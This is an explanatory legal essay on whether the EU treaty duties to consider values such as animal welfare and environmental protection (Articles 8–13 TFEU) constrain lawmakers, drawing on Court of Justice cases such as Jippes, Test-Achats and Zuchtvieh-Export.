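# Do legal duties to consider a value constrain technology regulation?

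## What is a legal duty to consider a value?

Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, obliges the EU and its member states to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" because animals are "sentient beings". The obligation applies when they make or carry out policy on agriculture, fisheries, transport, the internal market (the EU's area of free trade and common product rules), research and technological development, or space. The article ends with an exception that requires the EU and the member states to respect national laws and customs, in particular those on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The court cases on this exception have concerned slaughter without stunning.

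A duty to consider is a legal obligation to take a value into account when deciding, without an obligation to reach a particular result. One example is Article 13 in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), which requires full regard for animal welfare. The article is one sentence long and sets no minimum cage size and no penalty. A farm minister who has paid full regard to the welfare of hens may still vote to keep the cages. Lawyers call a treaty article that builds a value into policies made for other purposes an integration clause or a horizontal clause. Such a clause should lead to mainstreaming, the practice of considering the value in every policy field instead of leaving it to one department.

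Opinions differ on how much such a duty achieves. In April 2026 the *Letter to EC on Article 13 TFEU* (2026) told Olivér Várhelyi, the European commissioner responsible for animal welfare, that respect for the article had eroded until it risked becoming "a mere piece of window-dressing". The Dutch law professor Jans (2011), in *Stop the Integration Principle?*, judged that the EU's older environmental clause had "immense" effects in politics, administration and the courts.

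The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most EU legislation, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend and adopt it. Every law needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that gives the EU the power to adopt it. The treaties rank above legislation, so the Court of Justice can annul a law that breaches them. The Court also answers questions from national courts about what EU law means and whether it is valid.

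Article 13 TFEU supplies no legal basis for legislation, and the EU has no power over animal welfare as such. Psychogiopoulou (2022), in *The Horizontal Clauses of Arts 8-13 TFEU*, describes the article as a way of alerting the institutions to animals while they use powers they hold for other purposes. Simonin and Gavinelli, in Fondation Droit Animal's *Animal Welfare*, call it "an obligation to consider" and explain that laws on farmed animals therefore rest on the EU's agricultural power, laws on laboratory animals rest on its internal market power, and stray animals fall outside EU competence. Environmental protection has a stronger legal basis because the EU has a specific power to pass environmental laws and can also build environmental aims into its other laws.

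### Six clauses and their wording

Articles 8 to 13 each bring a value into policies made for other purposes, and almost every one uses different wording. The table lists them roughly from the firmest wording to the loosest.

| Article | Value | Operative words | Where it applies | In the treaties since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Environmental protection | "must be integrated" | All EU policies and activities | Single European Act |
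| 13 | Animal welfare | "pay full regard" | Listed policy fields | Amsterdam (as a protocol), Lisbon (as an article) |
| 9 | Employment, social protection, education, health | "shall take into account" | All EU policies and activities | Lisbon |
| 12 | Consumer protection | "shall be taken into account" | Other EU policies and activities | Amsterdam |
| 8 | Equality between women and men | "shall aim to" | All EU activities | Amsterdam |
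| 10 | Non-discrimination | "shall aim to" | All EU policies and activities | Lisbon |

The environmental lawyer Ludwig Krämer treats these differences as important. In ClientEarth's *Giving a voice to the environment*, he reads "must be" as leaving the institutions no choice about whether to integrate, "shall aim to" as requiring only best efforts, and "taken into account" as requiring only consideration. He adds that Article 11 is the only one of the clauses that refers to sustainable development, one of the EU's general objectives, and infers that environmental aims deserve particular attention when objectives compete.

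Jans is more doubtful. He finds it unclear what lawmakers have to integrate and how strongly, and he sees nothing in the treaty that gives the environment priority when it conflicts with other goals, such as free trade. On his reading, the clause guarantees that lawmakers at least consider the environment but leaves open how they should resolve such conflicts. Krämer partly agrees, since he accepts that a single measure need not achieve a high level of environmental protection as long as EU policy aims for one overall. The verb in Article 11 is firm, but the treaty does not define its object, "environmental protection requirements".

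Article 13's "full regard" should demand more than taking something into account. Article 13 is also the only one of the six clauses that names the member states alongside the EU, and the only one with a closed list of policy fields and a built-in exception. The order at the lower end of the table is debatable, because "aim to" sounds weak but names a result to work towards. Psychogiopoulou, who considers Article 11 the strongest of the group, concludes that the Court's rulings do not make clear how much attention lawmakers owe any of these values.

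Similar clauses appear elsewhere in the treaty, including ones on culture, regional development and poverty in developing countries. The separate clause on human health is worded more firmly than Article 9, which also covers health. Under the separate clause, a high level of health protection "shall be ensured".

### How the clauses entered the treaties

The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, did not contain the word "environment". European governments began an environmental policy in the early 1970s, and their first action programme, in 1973, called on planners to take environmental effects into account at the earliest possible stage of every decision. The Single European Act, a treaty revision in force from 1 July 1987, turned the idea into law by providing that environmental protection requirements "shall be a component of the Community's other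 policies".

The Maastricht Treaty, in force from November 1993, replaced this with "must be integrated into the definition and implementation of other Community policies". Jans regards the new verb as much more forceful. According to Krämer, however, the drafters changed the text because some in the negotiations feared that the 1987 wording might have direct effect, which would have let people rely on it in court without further legislation.

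For the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, the Commission proposed repeating the clause in the chapters on agriculture, transport and competition. The governments found this too repetitive, so they moved the single clause to the front of the treaty, where it plainly covered every policy. They also added the reference to sustainable development at Sweden's request. Early drafts of the EU constitution, which the member states negotiated in the 2000s but never ratified, left the clause out of the opening part, and it returned only in the last days of drafting. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, kept the Amsterdam wording and placed it beside the other five clauses.

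In 1987 the environment had the only integration clause in the treaty, and Jans thinks that the clauses added since have weakened it. After Lisbon, he complains, "everything has to be taken into account with everything!" He fears what he calls reversed integration, in which officials lower an environmental standard because they must also weigh employment, consumers and other concerns. Nic Shuibhne (2018), in *Deconstructing and reconstructing Article 7 TFEU*, likewise finds no ranking among the clauses and no guidance on how lawmakers could take all of the EU's objectives into account at once.

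The animal clause was largely a British project. In 1992 the member states attached a declaration on animal welfare to the Maastricht Treaty. Four years later the British agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, announced that the government would seek a protocol placing "a formal legal obligation" on the Council, according to Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament. Britain tabled its draft that July. According to a parliamentary exchange in Hansard (1997), Germany preferred to add a contribution to better animal protection to the treaty's list of Community activities. This would have made animal protection one of the Community's own tasks, but the governments settled on a duty to consider animal welfare.

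In EUR-Lex's *Protocol (No 33) on protection and welfare of animals* (2006), that duty covered agriculture, transport, the internal market and research, and the phrase "sentient beings" appeared only in the preamble. The Lisbon Treaty moved the text into the body of the treaty, added fisheries, technological development and space, and put the reference to sentience in the operative sentence. It left the exception for rites, traditions and heritage unchanged.

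### Bans, thresholds and rights

Other legal tools settle more in advance than a duty to consider does. A ban rules out an act whatever the reasons for it. EU food law prohibits health claims on alcoholic drinks, so a winemaker may not advertise a wine as "easily digestible" even if it is. A threshold fixes a quantity that an inspector can check, as in the EU animal transport regulation's rules on journey times, rest periods, and feeding and watering intervals. A right belongs to someone. Article 16 TFEU gives "everyone" the right to the protection of personal data and has independent authorities oversee compliance.

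A duty to consider a value requires the decision-maker to take it into account, but it does not entitle anyone to a particular decision. The evidence of compliance is in the decision-making process, in what officials studied, what they weighed and what reasons they gave. If they leave no record of this, an outsider can hardly tell whether they considered the value and decided against it or ignored it.

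Krämer wants to close that gap by linking the duty to the public's right to environmental information under EU law. In his view, that right requires the institutions to explain how each significant measure serves a high level of environmental protection, or admit that it does not. He cites the Commission's 2011 transport strategy as a failure to do this. Its impact assessment, a study of a proposal's likely effects, compared four options and found one of them best for the environment, but the strategy did not explain whether the Commission had chosen that option, or why. Under Krämer's proposal, the Commission could still choose an environmentally worse option, as long as it did so openly.

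### Four routes from a duty to a decision

A duty to consider a value matters most visibly when the Court of Justice annuls an EU law because its makers ignored that value. Someone with standing, the right to bring a case, must ask the Court to do so. De Witte argues in *Conclusions* that the clauses that impose such duties are legally binding, so the Court can test EU measures against them. However, Psychogiopoulou found in 2022 that no EU law had yet been annulled on this ground.

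A court can also use the clause to interpret another law without striking that law down. For example, a regulation might set rest periods for animals in transit but leave open whether they still apply once the lorry leaves the EU. Article 13 would give a judge a reason to choose the interpretation that protects the animals for longer.

Governments can invoke the value to defend a restriction. Denmark once allowed beer and soft drinks to be sold only in returnable containers. This burdened foreign producers, who had to organise the return of their bottles. In 1988 the Court of Justice accepted that environmental protection can justify such a barrier to trade. According to Jans, the integration clause later helped to justify even barriers that discriminated directly against foreign goods.

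The last route is the hardest to observe, because officials who know that they must consider a value may change a draft before anyone outside sees it. De Witte notes that the clauses seldom appear in EU legislation and are more common in policy papers and the impact assessments that precede legislative proposals. This could mean that officials consider the value early, while a proposal can still change, or that they merely cite the clauses in documents that bind nobody.

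Some of these effects give lawmakers more freedom. Jans regards the "enabling function" of the environment clause as arguably its most important legal consequence. This function lets the EU pursue environmental aims under its powers over trade, farming or public purchasing. A government defending a bottle rule gains freedom in the same way. This freedom helps lawmakers who already care about the value but puts no pressure on others.

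### Constraint, output and outcome

A duty constrains decision-makers when it leads them to decide differently than they would have without it. Constraint in this sense is separate from output, which is a changed text, plan or budget, and from outcome, which is a changed condition in the world, such as fewer hens in cages.

A duty to consider a value can produce many documents but little constraint, because officials can comply on paper by describing what they already planned to do. In 1998 EU leaders meeting in Cardiff invited the ministers for each policy field to write strategies for integrating the environment into their work. In the first half of 2001 eight of the nine groups of ministers involved produced further papers. But some of the strategies did little more than describe past policies, existing laws and initiatives already under way, according to *Environmental policy integration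 in the EU* (2012), a chapter in a manual from the Institute for European Environmental Policy.

Legislation poses the same difficulty, since lawmakers who mention a value in a law may have wanted to protect it anyway. For example, a 1991 EU directive set minimum standards for protecting calves, and the Council amended it on 20 January 1997 (Hansard, 1998). Governments did not agree on the animal welfare protocol until that June, and it took effect in 1999. If the Council had amended the directive three years later, the preamble could have cited the protocol, and a reader might have credited the protocol with standards that the Council was willing to adopt without it.

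Muir, Davio and van der Meulen (2022) raise a similar doubt about equality in *The Horizontal Equality Clauses (Arts 8 & 10 TFEU)*, describing the individual clauses as "an empty vessel". Equality concerns had entered EU lawmaking before the clauses existed. Stronger evidence of constraint would be a draft that officials rewrote after an assessment, or a judgment that would have gone the other way without the clause.

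## Can a court strike down an EU law that ignored the value?

The Court of Justice can annul a law for breaching one of the clauses in Articles 8 to 13, but Psychogiopoulou found no example up to 2022. The Court had mostly cited the clauses to support a law's validity, and when it did find a law invalid, it gave another ground. This is partly because few people can bring such a case, and partly because the Court demands little of lawmakers when it hears one.

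### Who can bring the case

Suppose the EU adopted a regulation allowing hauliers to drive calves for longer without a rest, and nobody involved had considered the calves' welfare. Only the Court of Justice could strike the regulation down. A national judge who thinks an EU law is invalid must refer the question to the Court and cannot set the law aside.

The direct route is an action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU. Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can bring one within two months of a law's publication, without showing that the law affects it. A government could therefore challenge the calf regulation purely out of concern for calves. But it would need a reason to oppose other governments over the issue, and a government that voted for the law would be unlikely to sue. The End the Cage Age lawsuit raises different questions because it challenges the Commission's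 failure to propose a law.

Private parties face a much harder test. To challenge legislation, they must show that it concerns them directly and individually. The Court defined "individually" in *Plaumann* (1963). Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, had challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its customs duty on the fruit. The Court held that a decision addressed to someone else concerns a person individually only if it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them, or because of circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, much as if they were its addressee. Plaumann did not qualify because anyone could start importing clementines at any time.

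This test suits environmental cases badly, because the more people a polluting law harms, the less any one of them stands out. In 1998 the Court turned away Greenpeace and local residents who had challenged EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands. In 2021 it turned away families from several countries who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak and that climate change harmed each of them in a particular way. The Lisbon Treaty dropped the requirement of individual concern for some "regulatory acts", but in 2013, in a case brought by Inuit seal hunters and others, the Court decided that legislation does not count as a regulatory act.

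The remaining route is indirect. Someone with a dispute before a national court argues that the national measure at issue rests on an invalid EU law, and the national judge refers the question to the Court of Justice. Most of the important cases on the clauses reached the Court this way. On a reference, the Court declares a law invalid instead of annulling it, but the practical effect is much the same, and the two-month limit does not apply. The claimant still needs a national measure to challenge, standing under national rules and a judge willing to refer the question.

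The Aarhus Convention, an international agreement on access to justice in environmental matters, helps environmental groups gain standing in national courts, because it has led the Court to press national judges to hear them. *Turning 'public interest litigation' into a positive obligation deriving from Article 47* (2023), a commentary on a ruling about a German environmental association, cites research showing that Swedish courts changed their attitude to such groups under pressure from EU law. Animal welfare groups cannot count on the same treatment. *Animal welfare before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Vomáčka, 2019) notes that EU environmental law mostly treats farm animals as products or as a source of emissions.

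### What the challenger has to prove

In a paper for the Cardiff summit in June 1998, the Commission told EU leaders that compliance with the environmental clause was "in principle subject to judicial control". It compared the clause to subsidiarity, the rule that the EU should act only where the member states cannot achieve an aim well enough themselves. But the Court reviews subsidiarity lightly too, so the comparison gave little reason to expect strict review.

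A month later, the Court showed how it would exercise such control in *Bettati* and *Safety Hi-Tech*, two disputes between Italian businesses. An EU regulation had banned chemicals called HCFCs from fire extinguishers while still allowing halons, which do more damage to the ozone layer. The Court agreed to examine whether the regulation was compatible with the treaty's environmental aims. But it said that the institutions had to balance the environment against other objectives, and that judges could intervene only if the lawmakers had committed "a manifest error of appraisal". The Court found no such error, and added that a high level of protection need not be the highest that is technically possible. Misonne (2023), in *High Level of (Environmental) Protection*, explains that the opposite answer would have put at risk every EU law that fell short of the strictest available standard.

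Under the manifest-error standard, judges check whether the lawmakers made an obvious mistake, misused their powers or plainly overstepped the limits of their discretion. They apply this standard to laws that involve complex political, economic and social choices, which include most laws that an integration clause could affect. Showing that experts disagree with the lawmakers is usually not enough, and arguing that the lawmakers struck the wrong balance is weaker still. In farm policy, according to Jans, the Court lets the institutions temporarily put one treaty objective ahead of the others, provided they do not make the others impossible to achieve.

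A more promising claim is that the lawmakers never considered the value at all. Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed proposed a test for this in Case C-161/04. An advocate general is a member of the Court who gives a public, non-binding opinion before the judges decide. Austria had challenged a 2003 regulation on lorries crossing its territory, which it considered too lenient. In January 2006 Geelhoed accepted that the environmental clause obliged lawmakers to take due account of ecological interests when making other policies. But he thought a breach could invalidate a law only if lawmakers had manifestly failed to take those interests into account or had completely disregarded them. The case ended without a judgment, so the judges neither adopted nor rejected his test.

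The imaginary calf regulation would probably fail Geelhoed's test, if the test extended to Article 13, because nobody had thought about the calves. But it would very likely survive if an official had added one paragraph to the file conceding that longer journeys exhaust calves and concluding that cheaper transport matters more. A judge applying the test would not examine whether the official had used current science or compared a milder alternative, or how much weight the official had given the suffering. Most real disputes are about these matters, since a modern proposal with an impact assessment will seldom omit the environment. The test also lets officials protect a law simply by mentioning the value.

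### *Jippes*: six pets and a vaccination ban

The fullest argument about a duty to consider animals is in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Jippes and Others* (2001). Foot-and-mouth disease had broken out in the Netherlands that spring. Ms Jippes kept four sheep and two goats as pets, according to Agence Europe's *European policy to combat foot-and-mouth disease is not contrary to Community law* (2001), and wanted to vaccinate them. A 1990 directive had ended routine vaccination across the Community in favour of killing infected and exposed herds, and the Dutch agriculture minister refused her request. Jippes and two local branches of the national animal protection association took the minister to court. The Dutch judges referred the case on 26 April as a matter of exceptional urgency, and the Court of Justice ruled on 12 July.

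Jippes mainly argued that EU law contained an unwritten general principle that animals should not suffer unnecessarily. General principles rank above legislation, so a law that breaches one is invalid. She accepted that lawmakers could cause pain if they had weighed it against a justified aim, but argued that in 1990 the Council had thought only of the profitability of farming. She also argued that even if animal welfare was merely an interest to take into account, refusing to do so would breach the Amsterdam protocol, the forerunner of Article 13.

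The Commission, the Council and several governments replied that vaccination would not work. The virus has seven types and protection lasts six months, so farmers would have to vaccinate 300 million animals twice a year. Tests at the time could not tell vaccinated animals from infected ones, so the disease could persist undetected, and importing countries would restrict the Community's meat and livestock. The institutions also argued that their policy served animal welfare, because the Court had to consider the health of all the Community's animals, not only that of six pets, and slaughter without vaccination was the best way to rid the herds of a painful disease. The Dutch government added that the protocol had come after the 1990 directive.

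The Court rejected the general principle because animal welfare was not among the treaty's objectives, and the protocol covered only four policy fields and made an exception for national rites and customs. But it accepted that the institutions had to take the health and protection of animals into consideration, and that the protocol reinforced this obligation. The Court said judges could check whether lawmakers had fulfilled the obligation, "in particular, in the context of a review of the proportionality of the measure". A measure is proportionate if it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary and causes no disadvantages out of proportion to that aim.

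So judges could enforce the duty, but the test they used was weak. According to the official summary of the Court of Justice of the EU's *Jippes Case* (2001), a farm law fails only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its lawmakers' objective. Judges assess any forecast behind the law by the information available at the time, so a law does not become unlawful because it later turns out badly. The Court upheld the ban, which was meant to control foot-and-mouth disease. The Council had weighed the ban's overall advantages and drawbacks, the ban followed international recommendations, and emergency vaccination remained possible.

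A law can control a disease very well and still treat animals very badly, and a review that starts from the law's purpose will tend to overlook this. Comparing a law's disadvantages with its aims leaves some room for the animals' interests, but the Court did not indicate how much harm would be too much. *Jippes* is also an imperfect test of how the Court would treat a law that ignored animal welfare, because the lawmakers had a reasonable argument that their policy spared more animals than it killed.

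Vomáčka reports that some lawyers were disappointed because they had expected more of the protocol. In 2008 the Court repeated its conclusions in cases about export subsidies for live cattle and a Belgian list of permitted pets. Article 13 keeps so much of the protocol's wording that Vomáčka is not surprised the Court still treats animal welfare as a legitimate public interest and goes no further. The 2020 ruling on ritual slaughter gave Article 13 unusual prominence, but it concerned a Flemish decree and left the EU's own regulation unchanged.

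### Sex-based insurance premiums

*Test-Achats* (2011) is the judgment that comes closest to striking down an EU law under a clause. A 2004 directive required insurers to offer men and women the same premiums and benefits after a transitional period. It also let member states keep differences where sex was a determining factor in assessing risk, as it can be in life or car insurance. Belgium used this exception. The consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the exception was valid.

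The Court cited Article 8, on equality between women and men, early in its reasoning. According to Psychogiopoulou, it held that the Council had to follow that article when using its power to combat sex discrimination. The EU could pursue equality in stages and choose when to act in light of economic and social conditions, but once it acted, its measures had to contribute coherently to that goal. The exception had no end date, so it could have lasted indefinitely. The Court found it incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibit discrimination and guarantee equality between women and men, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

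Psychogiopoulou suggests that a permanent exception could amount to complete disregard of equality, and so to a manifest error. If that is right, a court might one day, in an equally extreme case, strike down a law under a clause like Article 8 alone. Her reading fits Geelhoed's test, but the judgment does not depend on it. The exception would have breached the two Charter articles even without Article 8. The Court seems unlikely to have gone as far if it had only a duty to "aim to" promote equality to rely on. A challenge on behalf of animals could not have succeeded in the same way, because the Charter does not mention them. Its article on the environment, Article 37, mostly restates the duty to integrate and creates no express right to a clean environment.

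### Cases in which the clause supported the law

The strongest statement that the clauses bind lawmakers comes from a case about posted workers, whom an employer sends temporarily to another member state. A 2018 directive strengthened their rights, including on pay. Hungary asked the Court to annul it, arguing that its real purpose was to protect workers, so it should have been based on the treaty's social policy article instead of the power to regulate services. The Court dismissed the action in December 2020. It held that lawmakers who regulate the freedom to provide services must also respect the objectives of Article 9, including a high level of employment and adequate social protection. It reasoned that lawmakers could meet those objectives only if they could update old rules as circumstances changed, for instance after new countries with lower wages had joined the EU.

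Psychogiopoulou concludes that the clauses impose a legal requirement, which she reads as a duty not to undermine their objectives by disregarding them. But the case did not test whether that duty can be used against lawmakers, because Hungary objected to how the directive protected workers, and the clause helped the lawmakers win.

The environmental clause played the same part in *E.ON Biofor Sverige* (2017). The company brought biogas into Sweden from Germany through the gas network. To count towards renewable energy targets, biofuels had to meet sustainability criteria, and a 2009 directive required companies to prove this by "mass balance". Under that system a company may mix sustainable and other fuel, as long as it sells no more fuel as sustainable than the amount of sustainable fuel it put in. The Swedish energy authority objected to how the company applied the system to pipeline gas,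 and a Swedish court hearing the dispute asked the Court whether the directive was valid. The Court found that choosing mass balance required complex economic and technical assessments and that the lawmakers had stayed within their discretion. It cited Article 11 together with the duty to aim for a high level of environmental protection in internal market laws. Misonne notes that the judgment treats Article 11 as an obligation. But the challenger was an energy company that wanted easier rules for pipeline gas, and nobody argued that the directive did too little for the environment.

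In *Liga van Moskeeën* (2018), mosques and Islamic organisations challenged an animal protection rule in a 2009 EU regulation. The rule allows slaughter without stunning for religious rites only in approved slaughterhouses. In Flanders, these slaughterhouses could not meet demand during the Islamic Feast of the Sacrifice, and the regional government had stopped authorising temporary sites. The challengers argued that the regulation infringed freedom of religion. They also invoked the exception in the second half of Article 13, arguing that EU lawmakers had failed to respect Belgian customs as it requires. The Court found no breach of Article 13 because the challengers had not clearly identified the Belgian rules and customs in question.

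The Court also rejected the religious freedom argument, treating the requirement to use an approved slaughterhouse as neutral. Vomáčka cites the lawyer Anne Peters's objection that only Muslims need to slaughter so many animals within a feast of a few days, so the burden falls on them. The judgment implies that the Court will review an EU law against Article 13 if a claimant brings specific evidence, but it does not indicate what would happen to a law whose makers had failed to consider animal welfare.

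### No annulments, and few attempts

Of the judgments on Articles 8 to 13 that Psychogiopoulou examines, only two involved challenges that relied directly on those articles to contest an EU law. One was *Liga van Moskeeën*. In the other, *Z.* (2014), a woman in Ireland who had had a baby through a surrogate mother was refused paid leave, and the case raised the validity of EU equality law under Articles 8 and 10. The Court decided that her situation fell outside the directives concerned and did not examine their validity. With so few attempts, the absence of annulments is weak evidence of how the Court would treat a flagrant case, though the small number of challenges is better evidence that lawyers see little chance of winning.

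Psychogiopoulou adds that the Court rarely relies on a clause alone and usually cites similar provisions alongside it. She suspects that the Charter, which became binding in December 2009, has made the clauses less important by covering many of the same values. Soon after the Lisbon Treaty multiplied the clauses, Jans predicted that the Court would defer to lawmakers even more, because they now had more objectives to balance. The Court has not annulled a law under the environmental clause since then, which fits his prediction but cannot confirm it, because the Court had not done so before Lisbon either.

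Her count stops in 2022. In 2024 the Court did strike down part of the Mobility Package, a major set of EU rules on road haulage, but on a different ground. Seven member states, including Lithuania, Bulgaria and Poland, had challenged the package. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024), the judges annulled a rule requiring lorries to return to their company's operational centre every eight weeks, because the lawmakers had not shown that they had enough information to assess its proportionality. The rest of the package largely survived. The Commission later told the Parliament that it did not plan to reinstate the rule, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not reverse annulment of provision on return of vehicles*.

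The Mobility Package judgment does not break the pattern, and a single case cannot replace a new count, but it does suggest a better argument for future challengers. The Court had already annulled an EU support scheme for cotton in 2006, after Spain showed that the Council had left labour costs out of its calculations. In such cases the judges check whether the lawmakers had the relevant facts when they made their choice, not whether they chose well. An animal welfare group or a sympathetic government could argue that nobody can pay "full regard" to the needs of animals without knowing how a law will affect them. To accept this, the Court would have to extend its reasoning from economic costs to the values in the clauses. That modest step would cover cases that Geelhoed's test does not, such as the calf regulation with its single uninformed paragraph.

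### Does Article 11 create enforceable rights?

Nowag (2018), in *Article 11 TFEU and Environmental Rights*, finds that the environmental clause's wording, its place in the treaties and the possibility of annulment support the idea that Article 11 establishes an environmental right. In a case about a European Investment Bank loan, Advocate General Juliane Kokott argued that Article 11, read with the Charter and the treaty's environmental chapter, requires every EU institution and body to comply with environmental law, whichever powers it is using. The Court has applied the clause even to nuclear energy, in the Hinkley Point C case.

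Nowag nevertheless concludes that Article 11 does not amount to a right of its own, because private parties struggle to obtain standing and the Court reviews lawmakers so lightly. He thinks it can strengthen other rights, and that individuals and environmental groups may derive claims from it in combination with those rights. His conclusion seems the better reading of the judgments, because a right gives its holder very little if almost nobody can take it to court and a lawmaker can satisfy it with a short acknowledgement.

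Misonne is more hopeful, partly because the Court does not treat all EU acts alike. She thinks laws based on the treaty's environmental chapter are the hardest to challenge, because member states can make up for a weak EU standard by adopting stricter rules. Internal market laws often do not allow this, so one might count as a manifest error if it drastically reduced protection across the EU or applied the lowest national standard everywhere.

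Decisions that the Commission takes under an existing law are much easier to challenge. In 2007 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled a Commission directive that had approved the weedkiller paraquat. Sweden had brought the case, and the court found a breach of the principle that EU policy must ensure a high level of protection. The Commission was applying a pesticides law that already set safety requirements, so the judges could check its decision against them. When lawmakers write a new law, judges may have only the clause itself to check it against.

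Defenders of the clauses reply that a duty can matter even if no court annuls a law for breaching it. *The Importance of Setting a Target* (Misonne, 2015) argues that the requirement of a high level of environmental protection is more than symbolic, because it lends legitimacy to bold decisions and prevents lawmakers from manifestly dismissing the environment. The enabling function that Jans stresses does not depend on annulments either.

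The judgments support the first of Misonne's effects, since the clauses helped the EU to defend both the posted workers directive and the biofuel rules. Her claim about prevention is harder to test, because the Court would annul nothing if lawmakers always gave the environment some consideration, but also if its standard were too lax to catch those who did not. How officials prepare laws is better evidence, and Misonne's own later findings are discouraging. In 2023 she found that the requirement of a high level of protection was often obscure or even invisible in the legislative process, and that the documents for the Commission's impact assessments did not treat it as a separate criterion.

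## Do the treaty clauses change how courts read laws and what national governments may do?

The integration clauses have been more successful in cases that don't challenge the validity of an EU law. Courts cite them to interpret unclear laws, and governments cite them to defend restrictions on trade or fundamental rights. The Court of Justice nearly always gives other reasons as well, so a citation is poor evidence that the clause changed the result. A better test is whether the Court would probably have decided the same way without it.

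### Cattle bound for Uzbekistan

In 2012 the German company Zuchtvieh-Export planned to send 62 cattle by lorry from Kempten in Bavaria to Andijan in Uzbekistan, about 7,000 kilometres away. Under the EU's 2005 regulation on animal transport, cattle may travel for 14 hours, then must have at least an hour to rest and drink before travelling for up to another 14. The haulier must then unload them, feed and water them, and let them rest for at least 24 hours. The company's journey log, a plan that the authorities in Kempten had to approve, included two such stops outside the EU, at Brest in Belarus and Karaganda in Kazakhstan, with 146 hours of travel between them. On that stretch the cattle would eat and drink without leaving the lorry. The authorities refused to clear the consignment, and the company went to court, arguing that the regulation did not apply outside the EU.

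The regulation's text allowed both readings, because it applies to transport "within the Community" but also covers checks on animals leaving the EU. The company added that the countries on the route had few clean places to unload cattle, so extra stops would expose the animals to injury and infection, and that Russian authorities usually prohibited unloading. Advocate General Yves Bot agreed that the regulation applied only inside the EU. He pointed out that animals entering the EU have to travel under EU standards only from the border onwards. The Commission took a middle position, under which only the basic requirements, such as the ban on causing undue suffering, would apply abroad.

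In *Zuchtvieh-Export* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union went further than the Commission had asked. The regulation defines a journey as the entire transport operation from departure to destination, and its rules on journey logs are no lighter for trips to non-EU countries. A company must therefore submit a realistic plan showing that it will comply all the way to the destination. If the law or official practice of a transit country definitely makes full compliance impossible, the authority may accept a plan that protects the animals equally well by other means.

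In Psychogiopoulou's reading of the case, the Court used Article 13 to decide how far the regulation reached. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Protection for animals under EU law* (2015), gives the same impression because it opens with the treaty duty to animals. But in the judgment itself, Article 13 appears in one preliminary paragraph, and the reasoning that follows relies on the regulation's own provisions. The Court would very probably have ruled the same way without Article 13. Vomáčka describes an earlier case, *ZVK*, in which the Court counted loading and unloading as part of an animal's travel time because the 1991 transport directive aimed to keep journeys short. That directive was older than the animal welfare protocol.

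Another explanation for the ruling has little to do with animals. Lawrence (2015) places it in a line of cases in which the Court accepted a modest link with EU territory as enough to regulate conduct abroad. For example, the Court had allowed the EU to charge foreign airlines for emissions outside European airspace if their flights landed in the EU. In *Zuchtvieh-Export* the link was the permit, which a German authority had to issue. Lawrence expected the ruling to improve conditions for millions of animals a year, but the same national authorities that issue permits must enforce it. ALAW's *EU Live Exports* (2023), a briefing from a British association of animal welfare lawyers, alleges that many member states and exporters ignore the ruling.

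### Organic beef from animals slaughtered without stunning

In 2012 the French association Œuvre d'assistance aux bêtes d'abattoirs asked the agriculture minister to stop the sale of beef patties that were certified halal and labelled organic. It argued that meat could not meet the high welfare standards of organic farming if the animals were slaughtered without stunning, which makes them unconscious first. A court in Versailles asked the Court of Justice whether EU law, including Article 13, allowed the organic label on such meat.

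The organic farming regulation required producers to keep an animal's suffering to a minimum throughout its life, including at slaughter, but did not name a slaughter method. In *Œuvre d'assistance aux bêtes d'abattoirs* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union therefore relied on the 2009 slaughter regulation, which makes stunning the general rule and allows slaughter without it only as an exception, to protect religious freedom. Scientific studies had shown that stunning before slaughter harms welfare the least. The Court reasoned that a precise cut with a sharp knife can reduce a conscious animal's suffering but cannot keep it "to a minimum". It also wanted consumers to be able to trust that organic meat met the highest standards, so it ruled that meat from animals slaughtered without stunning could not carry the organic label.

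In *Œuvre d'assistance aux bêtes d'abattoirs*, Advocate General Nils Wahl (2018) had recommended the opposite. He noted that the organic rules covered housing and husbandry in detail but did not ban slaughter without stunning. He inferred that the ordinary slaughter rules applied in full, including their religious exception. He thought it seemed contradictory to apply the slaughter regulation's general rule without its exception. He did not think religious freedom was at stake either way, because Jews and Muslims could still buy kosher and halal meat, and no religious rule required them to eat organic food.

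Wahl's objection is strong from the producers' point of view, since they could not have found this condition in the organic rules. But the Court had the better argument about purpose, because an exception that lawmakers made for religious reasons is weak evidence of what they considered good for animals.

Article 13 probably did not decide this case either, though it played a larger part than in *Zuchtvieh-Export*. The Court cited it when explaining the aim of the slaughter regulation and included it in its formal answer. Psychogiopoulou thinks Article 13 connected the slaughter and organic regulations. But the Court's first reason for connecting them was that the slaughter regulation deals specifically with slaughter, and Wahl connected them without relying on Article 13. The result depended mostly on the phrase "kept to a minimum" in the organic rules. If those rules had merely required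 compliance with ordinary welfare law, Article 13 could hardly have supplied the stricter standard.

### The Flemish stunning requirement

In July 2017 the Belgian region of Flanders ended the religious exception to its stunning requirement. Since January 2019 slaughterhouses there have had to stun animals even for religious rites, though in that case with a reversible method that does not kill the animal. According to Religion Clause, a blog on law and religion, the Flemish government argued that an animal stunned by electric current would soon wake up unharmed if nobody cut its throat, so a cut made immediately after stunning would kill it purely through loss of blood. The government hoped this would meet the religious requirement that the animal be alive and bleed to death.

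Jewish and Muslim organisations challenged the decree before the Belgian Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that the compromise misunderstood the rite. Under the precepts they follow, the animal must be whole and healthy when the knife touches it. Stunning breaks this rule because it injures the animal first, even if the animal could have recovered. Muslim authorities disagree about this, and Wahl noted that some accept electrical stunning as long as it leaves the animal's vital functions intact. For believers who do not accept it, the legislature had in effect decided what their religion required.

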